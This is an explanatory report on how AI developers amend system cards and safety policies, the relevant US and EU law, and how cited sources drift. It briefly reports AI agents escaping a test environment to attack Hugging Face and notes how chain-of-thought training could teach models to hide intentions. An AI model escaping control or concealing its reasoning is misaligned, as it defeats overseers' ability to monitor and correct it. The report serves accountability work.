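A change in how a risk is described can be hard to interpret when it occurs between cards. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In the June card for Fable 5, it called the risk "low but still not negligible". It referred readers to its latest Risk Report for the reasons and didn't mention any change in its view in that passage. Anthropic may have become more worried, or it may just have used a looser word. A changelog wouldn't settle this, because Anthropic didn't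 revise either statement.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 with a safeguard against using it to build competing frontier systems. The original description survives in articles by people who objected to it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that this safeguard, unlike its other new ones, would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective, possibly by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity ("steering vectors") or using a version with a small amount of extra training ("parameter-efficient fine-tuning").

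Many researchers were angry. Interconnects argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is itself misaligned, and asked why Anthropic didn't pass these requests to a weaker model, as it did with requests about hacking and biology. On June 10 Anthropic agreed to do so. It told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible "starting this week". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's apology to Wired: "We made the wrong tradeoff".

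Anthropic rewrote the card on June 11. The rewritten text is in the official PDF whose changelog has entries for June 11 and June 25. The table compares the new text with the passages of the original quoted in Interconnects and in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

| Detail | June 9 | June 11 |
|---|---|---|
| What the user learns | Nothing | Apps name the model that answered; the API gives a reason for blocking the request |
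| What happens to the request | Fable 5 answers it less well | Apps send it to an Opus model; the API blocks it by default |
| Estimated effect | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations | No estimate |
| Work it should leave alone | The vast majority of "coding work" | The vast majority of "AI development or research" |
| Reason for it | Concern about speeding up AI development, and recent models' ability to speed up their own | The general concern about speeding up AI development |

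This change was material. Under the original policy, a researcher who got a bad answer about training a large model couldn't tell whether Fable 5 had failed or Anthropic had limited it. Anyone who tested the model on such tasks in its first days may have underestimated it. Removing the traffic estimate also matters, because the new safeguard might affect a different share of requests and the rewritten section gives no figure.

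Anthropic kept part of the history in Section 7.6, on the model's welfare. It reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but that the launched version did not increase distress. It also notes that it has replaced the safeguard, which "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". But Anthropic does not state plainly, in that section or in the changelog, that it had meant to hide the safeguard from users. A reader of the current card could learn about the model's apparent distress without learning why so many people had complained. The changelog page links to a social media post from ClaudeDevs, but readers should be able to understand the card without it.

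Anthropic also deleted a footnote about how the earlier safeguard affected the model's alignment, calling it "no longer relevant". The footnote is still relevant to anyone investigating a strange answer from June 9 or 10, but they would need a copy of the original file to read it because the changelog doesn't include its text. Anthropic could have moved the old description and the footnote to an appendix, labeled with the dates they applied.

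"Starting this week" doesn't specify when each user got the new safeguard, and the changelog gives only the date of the rewrite.

The new text corrected the description of the product but didn't satisfy all the critics. Interconnects praised Anthropic for acting quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust, and Willison wanted the company to stop restricting these requests altogether.

### Restating an earlier promise

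A developer can also misdescribe its own promises. In the November 2025 system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that the model was close to a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. Its policy required an argument that any model past this threshold was safe enough. Anthropic therefore promised to write sabotage risk reports that met this requirement for "all future frontier AI models that clearly exceed Claude Opus 4.5's capabilities", without first deciding whether they had crossed the threshold.

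The first version of the Opus 4.6 card said an earlier Anthropic commitment covered "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". Five days after release, Anthropic added the word "frontier" to "accurately mirror" the original commitment. The new wording is still inaccurate because it omits the original's "clearly".

These words will matter more as Opus 4.5 gets older. In a year or two, a small, cheap model might be better than Opus 4.5 but far behind the best models then. The first wording would require a sabotage report for that model, while the corrected one probably wouldn't. The word "clearly" gives Anthropic more discretion if a model does better than Opus 4.5 on some tests and worse on others. Anthropic doesn't define either word in the original passage.

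The change is material because the uncorrected card supported a broader promise than Anthropic had made. The promise stayed the same, so the Opus 4.5 card is the one to quote. The changelog entry is otherwise very good because it gives the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change. But when a developer says it is restoring earlier language, it's worth checking the earlier document.

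Adding a statement can matter as much as changing one. On December 5, 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card to clarify that the company still avoided training on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Such training could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good while hiding what it intends to do. The section had not previously given readers this reason to trust the model's written reasoning.

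The later Fable 5 card makes this assurance less certain. In it, Anthropic disclosed that technical errors had caused "accidental chain-of-thought supervision" in a small fraction of Mythos 5's training, "as with some prior models". The passage doesn't name those models, so anyone relying on the added paragraph would need to check whether Opus 4.5 was one of them.

### Misattributed and outdated evidence

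The two corrections to the Mythos Preview card involve evidence from other sources. Anthropic removed a quotation that actually came from Opus 4.6. It was in Section 7.9, among anecdotes about the model's behavior, in a part of the card that Anthropic describes as largely qualitative. Removing it shouldn't change anyone's view of the risk unless it was an example of dangerous behavior.

The correction to Eleos AI Research's findings is harder to judge. Anthropic changed both the section on the outside assessment and the overview of all its welfare findings. An error that reached the overview more likely involved a main conclusion than a small detail. But readers can't apply the test without the old and new findings. They could look for an April 7 copy of the card or ask Eleos for the dated versions of its report.

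Eleos may have revised its report after Anthropic wrote its summary, or Anthropic may have worked from an old draft. Either way, a developer should ask an outside evaluator to approve the final wording, because readers give these findings extra weight, assuming they are independent.

METR deals with this problem by stating which version of a document it reviewed. It published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, each with an appendix on the differences. Anthropic had given METR the March version before updating the public one, and METR warned that the published wording might not be identical.

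### How OpenAI changed its reason for withholding a model

In February 2025, OpenAI published a paper on the safety of deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports. The paper seemed to link the company's decision about offering the model through its API to its research on the risk that AI could manipulate people's beliefs. OpenAI then told TechCrunch that it had worded the paper incorrectly. It revised the text to make clear that the research was separate from the decision.

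The original wording suggested that OpenAI was holding the model back for safety reasons. Readers could also have expected the company to finish its work on persuasion before offering the model to developers. The revised wording supported neither conclusion, so the edit materially changed both a statement about safeguards and an implied commitment.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rates the model "medium" for persuasion, and the company's rules allowed it to deploy models at that level, so the rules alone were no reason to keep the model out of the API. But that means the original text described an extra precaution, the kind outsiders would give a company credit for.

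The difference became more important in April, when OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, the rules behind its Preparedness evaluations. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might treat persuasion as a broader social issue or deal with it through usage restrictions. One critic accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

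OpenAI later made deep research versions of two models available to developers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. Under the original wording, a journalist could have asked what OpenAI had learned about persuasion in the meantime. The company could answer after the revision that the API release and its persuasion research had never been connected.

The card's opening pages are dated February 25, 2025, and include no revision notice. The clearest record of the change is a time-stamped note that TechCrunch added to its article.

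### The promise to define ASL-4

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with stricter protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Outsiders could use this promise to check whether the company was planning ahead.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely (2025) argued that the company did so without keeping a safety commitment it had made. Anthropic had updated its safety policy eight days before the release, and Lovely wrote that the new version did not publicly define ASL-4.

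Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". It had redefined the levels in October 2024 as sets of protections, and no longer had to define future levels in advance. It also told Lovely that the current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted that the policy had high-level thresholds, but pointed out that the 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", meaning tests that would show when a model was getting close to a threshold.

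One reader of the article suggested another possible defense, that Anthropic had perhaps not yet "reached" ASL-3 because it had adopted the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without determining that Opus 4 needed them. This may be right on a literal reading, but a company that can't rule out that its model needs ASL-3 protections already has good reason to know what the next level requires.

Removing the promise was a material change because the new policy dropped the old one's deadline. The removal wasn't entirely silent, since Anthropic's version history page didn't mention it but linked to a PDF comparing the two policies, which discussed it. Lovely added this point to the article after publication and described the update at the top, which some developers don't do when they update their safety reports.

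Few people would open a comparison of two long policies unless they already suspected that something was missing. Anthropic told Lovely that it couldn't change the policy at any time, because the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable. But the board can approve a change without the public learning what it was. Lovely suggested that the company flag any change important enough to require the trust's involvement. At the least, the version page should list every promise that Anthropic has dropped or weakened, with the old wording.

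Anthropic was entitled to revise a policy written when it knew less about its future models, and Lovely agreed that safety plans shouldn't be fixed forever. But a writer can still accurately say that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by a certain point and later dropped the deadline.

### When to publish a new document

Developers can amend a report or publish a new one. The better choice depends on why the old statement is no longer right.

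| Reason for the change | Best response |
|---|---|
| The text never matched the developer's view or actions | Amend it and add a correction notice |
| The developer has changed its mind | Publish a new document and link to it from the old one |
| The product has changed | Add a dated description and keep the old one |
| New evidence shows that the original statement was wrong | Publish the evidence and add a notice to every affected document |

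Anthropic followed this approach with Fable 5's alignment risk. In June it amended the summary to correct a mistake, changing the rating from "low" to "very low", and it announced its changed view in new documents in August and September. If it had instead changed the June card back to "low", readers could easily have thought that it was reversing its correction, when in fact it had become less confident about its models.

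The April change to the *Alignment Risk Update* is harder to classify. An amendment was enough if Anthropic had only worded the original statement badly, but if it had lost confidence in that statement, it should have published a new, dated one.

New evidence about an old safeguard can require both a new report and amendments to earlier documents. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. As a result, it revised its earlier rating for the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. The reviewer called this "a quiet retroactive downgrade". Any earlier document in which Anthropic relied on those classifiers during the gap overstated the protections. Each of those documents needs a notice, since its readers may never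 see the August report.

The Fable 5 card contains a similar correction to test results. Anthropic found a bug in its test of how much a model could speed up the training of a small language model. Earlier runs had used various types of processor, which affected the times. When Anthropic repeated the test on a single type, Mythos Preview's result rose from a 42-fold speedup to 61-fold. Mythos 5 achieved 70-fold, so its lead over Mythos Preview was about 14%, not the 64% a reader would have calculated from the originally published score. The correction therefore affects estimates of how quickly AI is getting better at AI research.

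Anthropic says in a footnote to the same results that its card for another model, Sonnet 4.6, gave a score of 16.53 when the correct figure was 22.33. The wrong number matches the score for Opus 4.5, so someone may have copied it from the wrong row. A reader of the Sonnet 4.6 card would have no reason to look for this correction on page 50 of a different model's card.

Amending a report can also create work for outside reviewers. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. One covered the text as of April 27, and the other took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. If Anthropic had published its changes as a numbered second version before METR finished, one review might have been enough.

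### The August 2026 estimate of AI-driven acceleration

In its updated review, METR (2026) thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. This problem, which became more important later in the year, affects how Anthropic applies its own policy, because the company's threshold for automated research is two years' worth of progress in one year.

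In the June card for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance was "well short of" causing a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the effect more strongly in its August Risk Report. The company said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

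In its November review of the August report, METR concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. If Anthropic had evidence of faster progress in August and left it out, it should correct the report, and the correction would be material because the estimate was close to the threshold. If it interpreted the same evidence differently from METR, it could leave its estimate in place and link to the review. It should describe any acceleration since August in a new report.

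It is unclear whether Anthropic has amended the August report since METR's review. Anyone citing the estimate should check the front of the current file for a changelog and mention METR's criticism.

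## What the law requires when a published report is changed or wrong

The two main American laws on the most advanced AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't require a developer to tell readers when it edits a system card. They do prohibit materially false statements about the most serious risks, and they require public notice when a developer materially changes its safety framework, which is its company-wide policy for testing for dangerous capabilities and limiting them. European rules go further and call for a changelog, but it goes in a report to a regulator, and the public may never see that report.

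### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and have extra duties. The law's publishing rules are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which Public.Law hosts online.

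Under subdivision (a), a large developer has to publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days under subdivision (b)(2) to publish the new framework and a justification for the change. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification", so the developer is the first to decide whether its own edit counts. With a 30-day deadline, a company could also follow a new rule for up to a month before the public can read it.

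Subdivision (c) covers the report issued with each model, which the law calls a transparency report. A developer must publish this report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement.

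Subdivision (c) doesn't cover edits to the report after release. A developer must publish a new report if it makes a big enough change to the model, but its own framework describes how it decides what is big enough. If the developer changes only the report's text, it doesn't have to publish a justification, as it would if it changed its framework.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which contains the full text of the law, includes no requirement to keep a changelog, retain old versions or correct errors. The closest provision is subdivision (f), under which a developer that redacts sensitive information from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years. If it redacted nothing, it can overwrite the card and delete the old file. The description of redactions must appear in "any published version",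 so a developer needs to check that it is still there after each revision. Renumbered footnotes broke one such reference in Anthropic's April 2026 risk update.

Even the rules on reporting safety incidents to the state don't require corrections. Under section 22757.13(c)(3), a developer that learns more after filing its first report "may" file an amended one.

### False statements and penalties in California

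Subdivision (e) is the part of SB 53 most likely to apply to an inaccurate system card. It prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A false claim that a model is very unlikely to help build a biological weapon could break this rule, but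 a wrong score on a test of medical answers almost certainly wouldn't, even if it misled hospitals.

A developer has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest belief therefore isn't enough if the company formed it carelessly. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exemption among the amendments that softened the bill. Another amendment lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

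Section 22757.15 of the final law sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The section applies to large developers that publish a noncompliant document, make a prohibited statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. The law also bans smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it contains no penalty for those developers.

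The good-faith exemption covers only statements. A large developer that misreads its own framework and leaves out a required safeguard can't rely on the exemption, although an honest mistake might reduce the penalty.

Enforcement depends on someone finding the problem. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues are more favorable in *Trust but Verify* (2026), describing a design in which companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and disclose evidence, while government bodies check their claims. But checking is much harder if a company can replace the published evidence without keeping the original.

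### New York's RAISE Act

New York's amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original law on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert.

The amendments brought the law very close to California's. Section 1421(2) of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same 30-day rule for material changes to a framework. Section 1421(3) requires a report with each new or substantially modified model, and section 1421(4) has the same ban on false statements, with the same good-faith exemption. Section 1421(5) contains the five-year rule for redacted information. As in California, developers don't have to publish a changelog, keep old versions or correct a system card.

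New York's law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's law leaves out those words. More detail would give readers more specific commitments to compare when the framework changes. The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Section 1427 states that the law doesn't give private individuals a right to sue.

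New York penalizes large developers for one kind of uncorrected error, which is false information in the ownership statement they must file with a state office. The statement lists a developer's owners, addresses and contacts, and the developer must renew it when that information materially changes. Under section 1428, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to correct false information in the statement. The daily penalty does not apply to errors in a system card, such as a wrong risk rating.

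The office could narrow this gap. Section 1429 lets it consider additional publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and a rule requiring dated changelogs seems to qualify. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

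California's reports are public, while similar disclosures under the EU AI Act go directly to regulators, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Article 55 also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risk.

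The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter has the developer send the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the EU market. This report is separate from a system card, though the two may cover many of the same tests.

Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident, a significant change in the model's abilities, or evidence that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

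Each updated Model Report must include a changelog that explains how and why the report changed, with a version number and date. This changelog is much closer to a proper correction notice than anything SB 53 requires. The developer must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update.

Developers keep supporting records on the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market (Measure 10.1). The Code's Transparency chapter has a similar ten-year rule for earlier versions of the technical documentation.

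The public gets much less information than regulators do. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and of any updates, only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. A regulator might therefore have a numbered history of a model's risk assessment while the public has only the latest system card.

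| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU rules, for a developer that signed the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a framework change require an explanation? | Yes, in public within 30 days, if the change is material | Same as California | Yes, in a changelog for the AI Office |
| Does an edited model report need a changelog? | No | No | Yes, in the AI Office's version |
| Must the developer keep old material? | Only redacted information, for five years | Same as California | Technical documentation, for ten years |
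| Must it correct errors? | No express duty | No express duty for system cards | Yes, if they materially undermine the safety case |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU penalty comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, not from the Code. It also covers giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

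### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation that a developer had broken SB 53. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. This was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

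OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

The dispute centered on a note in Section 5.2.1.5 of OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any internal use of a model with High hacking ability. It then stated its intended meaning and promised to make this clearer in future versions of the framework.

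The card supports part of the complaint. OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring didn't prevent harm adequately for a "Safeguards Report", the document in which it would have to show that its protections were sufficient. The main question is therefore whether the framework required more than this monitoring.

OpenAI's answer also depends on its claim about autonomy, which is weaker than it sounds. The company admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. It also reports there that a US government testing center saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". This is a reason to doubt that the simpler tests settled the question, though it doesn't prove the model could work alone for that long, since the center's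 experts were using it to look for software bugs.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. This argument is strong because OpenAI published its interpretation in the card for the model whose compliance depended on it.

Under SB 53, it matters whether the note explained the framework or changed it. If the framework always meant what OpenAI intended, the note only clarified it and the 30-day rule didn't apply. If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI breached it by using the model without them, and publishing a modified framework within 30 days wouldn't have undone the breach. The allegation is therefore plausible but unproven. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

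### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made another complaint in September. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, promising to assess each new model for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three for each risk. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra didn't include any of these tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

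OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices fit legal requirements. But the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so those results can't cover that risk.

This complaint looks stronger than the one in February because it depends less on interpreting an unclear sentence. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but left them out of the cards, it may have failed to publish results that section 22757.12(c)(2) requires. If it never assigned them, it may have failed to follow its own framework. OpenAI's best defense is probably that the law requires only "summaries" of assessments and that the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing the tiers. Adding the tiers to the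 cards now would help readers, but it might not fix a violation, because the law requires the results by the time of release.

### The lawsuits over AI agents

The largest state case against OpenAI in 2026 began with an incident, not an edited report. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the attack. The final law's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm.

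California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI anyway, and announced in September that his office had served the company with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026).

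A few days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also opens with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The plaintiffs are asking for court orders to change the companies' conduct, not for damages.

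### Consumer-protection and securities law

Consumer-protection laws can cover statements that SB 53 doesn't, such as a misstated hallucination rate. California's unfair competition law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A plaintiff generally has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. Private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property.

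Courts have often allowed people to use the ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other statutes. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's own penalty, but the statute preserves remedies under existing law. It is therefore unclear whether a private group could get a court order over a system card that breaks SB 53.

Florida sued OpenAI in June under the state's law against deceptive practices. The Attorney General makes the allegations about the company's public statements "upon personal knowledge" and all others only "upon information and belief". Similarly, outsiders who kept a copy of a report know firsthand what the company published, but not the rest.

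Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal antifraud rule for securities, an investor who sues has to show that a company made a materially false statement knowingly or recklessly. Courts generally judge the statement by what was true when the company made it. Some courts recognize a duty to correct a statement that was wrong from the start, but they agree less about whether a company must update one that was right at the time and later became outdated. The rules are stricter for the registration statement a company files to sell shares to the public, because investors can sue over a material error there without proving intent. A wrong claim in a system card therefore carries more legal risk if the company repeats it in that filing.

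### If a developer silently replaces a wrong rating

Suppose a large developer's staff rate the risk that a new model will help someone make a biological weapon as "moderate", but because of a copying error, the system card lists it as "low". Three weeks after release, an employee notices the error. The company replaces the file, leaves the cover date unchanged and tells nobody.

California's SB 53 doesn't require the company to announce the correction or keep the old file. The 30-day rule doesn't apply, because the company hasn't changed its framework. The original card may still have broken the law, because it gave the wrong result for an assessment that the company had to summarize, and "low" was probably a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The company would argue that its mistake was honest and reasonable. That would be a good defense to the false-statement charge if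 someone had checked the card properly, but a much weaker one if staff had known about the error for days before they fixed it.

The company would be in more serious trouble if its framework required extra safeguards for a "moderate" model and it had released the model with only the safeguards for a "low" one. It would then have failed to follow its framework, and the good-faith exemption doesn't cover that.

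In New York, the analysis from January 2027 would be almost the same, but the maximum penalty for a repeat violation would be higher. If the state office had by then made a rule requiring changelogs, the company's silent correction would also break that rule.

In the EU, the company's duty depends on where the error was. If only the public card was wrong, the company might have nothing to correct in its Model Report to the AI Office. If the Model Report also had the "low" rating and the error materially undermined its safety case, the company would have to update the report, explain the change in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. Readers of the public card might not learn about the error or any correction to the Model Report.

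A business customer that chose the model because of the "low" rating could have a claim, but would need evidence that it relied on the old card and lost money as a result. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to show that the company knew the rating was wrong or was reckless about it, so a copying error that nobody had noticed would probably not be enough.

An outsider with both files could prove that the rating changed, but not why it changed, when staff discovered the problem, or which safeguards were in place at launch. The company would have that information in its internal assessments and messages.

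The Attorney General can subpoena those records. SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, but their reports are exempt from California's public records law. Someone who suspected a violation could send the Attorney General both versions of the report, with the dates they were saved, and ask the office to find out which rating the company's staff had reached by the day of release.

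## Citing and correcting reports that can change

Scholars dealt with changing sources long before AI developers published system cards. Researchers have measured how often cited web pages change, and journals have rules for correcting articles, though they sometimes break them. Most of these rules would also work for system cards, but a company that publishes its own reports has no outside editor to enforce them.

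### How often cited web pages change

For *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues collected about 1.06 million links to ordinary web pages from scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012. For each link, they searched 19 web archives for the last copy saved before the article's publication and the first saved afterward. If the two copies matched on four measures of similarity, they assumed that the article's author had seen the same text. They found a matching pair for only about 30% of the links. In August 2015 they compared the saved text with the live pages, and 76% of the 241,091 pages they could check had changed.

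That figure includes very small edits. About 25% of the pages cited in 2012 were still stable three years later by the strict standard, compared with about 60 to 70% by a looser standard, a similarity score above 80 out of 100.

John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain relied on human judgment instead. They reported in the Columbia Journalism Review that a quarter of the links to specific pages in New York Times articles no longer worked. Reviewers read 4,500 pages that still loaded and found that 13% no longer had the information the article had referred to. The share was 4% for links from 2019 and 25% for links from 2009. One link in a 2008 article originally led to a New York City Council member's page, but later led to the website of whoever held the seat. A landing page that forwards visitors to the newest system card can mislead readers in the same way.

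In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) tested whether web pages that AI systems had cited in a 2023 dataset still supported the claims they were cited for. In October 2026, Zhang's software downloaded the pages, and a language model compared each one with its claim. At first, 21.9% of the pages seemed to have stopped supporting their claims. But in 217 of those 274 cases, the server had reported success while sending an error message, a test to block bots or a page without its main text. Without these failed downloads, the figure was 5.8%.

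| Study | What counted as drift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Any measurable change in the text | 76% of 241,091 links |
| Columbia Journalism Review | The page no longer had the information cited | 13% of 4,500 working links |
| Zhang | The page no longer supported the claim | 5.8% of 981 claims paired with sources |

The results differ so much mainly because the researchers counted different things. Jones and colleagues would count a spelling correction in a system card as drift. Zhang would count only a change that undermined the claim, which is close to the test for a material change. None of these studies focused on system cards, so the percentages can't predict how often a cited card will change.

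Jones and colleagues could confirm the original text for fewer than a third of their links, so anyone citing a card should save a copy instead of relying on an archive. Opening the saved file is also worthwhile, because it may contain an error page instead of the report.

### Silent corrections in journals

In March 2024 René Aquarius, a neurosurgery researcher in the Netherlands, noticed overlapping patterns in a figure in a published article and reported them on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss papers. A month later the figure had changed, with no notice, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024). Aquarius complained again, and the journal published a notice in July.

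*The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) lists 131 articles that publishers had changed without telling readers. According to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?*, the change affected content such as figures, data or text in 92 of them. In the rest, it affected details such as authors' names, conflict-of-interest statements or publication dates.

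Nobody knows how common stealth corrections are. The researchers found their cases by asking other volunteers who look for errors and by searching PubPeer for phrases such as "no erratum", so they could list only changes that someone had already noticed. One cancer journal published 76 of the 131 articles they listed. The list can't show whether stealth corrections are becoming more frequent, although Physics World called them a "growing trend" in a headline.

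Public attention led to few proper corrections. Physics World reports that five of the 131 articles received an official correction notice and nine an expression of concern, a warning that an article may have problems. Publishers restored the original version of 17 and retracted 11. At least 89 had none of these outcomes.

In an update, *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (2026), Aquarius and colleagues added 32 articles. The publisher Elsevier had told Retraction Watch that it didn't correct articles without a formal notice, but the researchers found three more Elsevier articles with silently replaced images. Elsevier retracted all three between four and 12 months after someone noticed the change, and until then readers had no warning that the articles might be unreliable.

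The update also includes 16 articles that the publisher MDPI had moved out of special issues. Each article had an author who was also an editor of the special issue. A directory of open-access journals can remove a journal if such articles make up too much of a special issue, and moving them lowered the share. MDPI argued that this wasn't a correction because it didn't affect the scientific record. That argument is reasonable for the research findings but not for the editorial process, which readers might also want to judge.

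A notice can be too vague to help. *Academ-AI* (2024) describes several articles in which authors had left the words "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button. In one case the publisher deleted the phrase and added a statement that it had republished the article "with minor changes" that didn't affect its academic content. Readers of the new version couldn't tell that the change concerned possible use of AI. If a changelog entry records only that a developer "clarified" a risk statement, readers can't tell what the change concerned either.

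### What journals put in a correction notice

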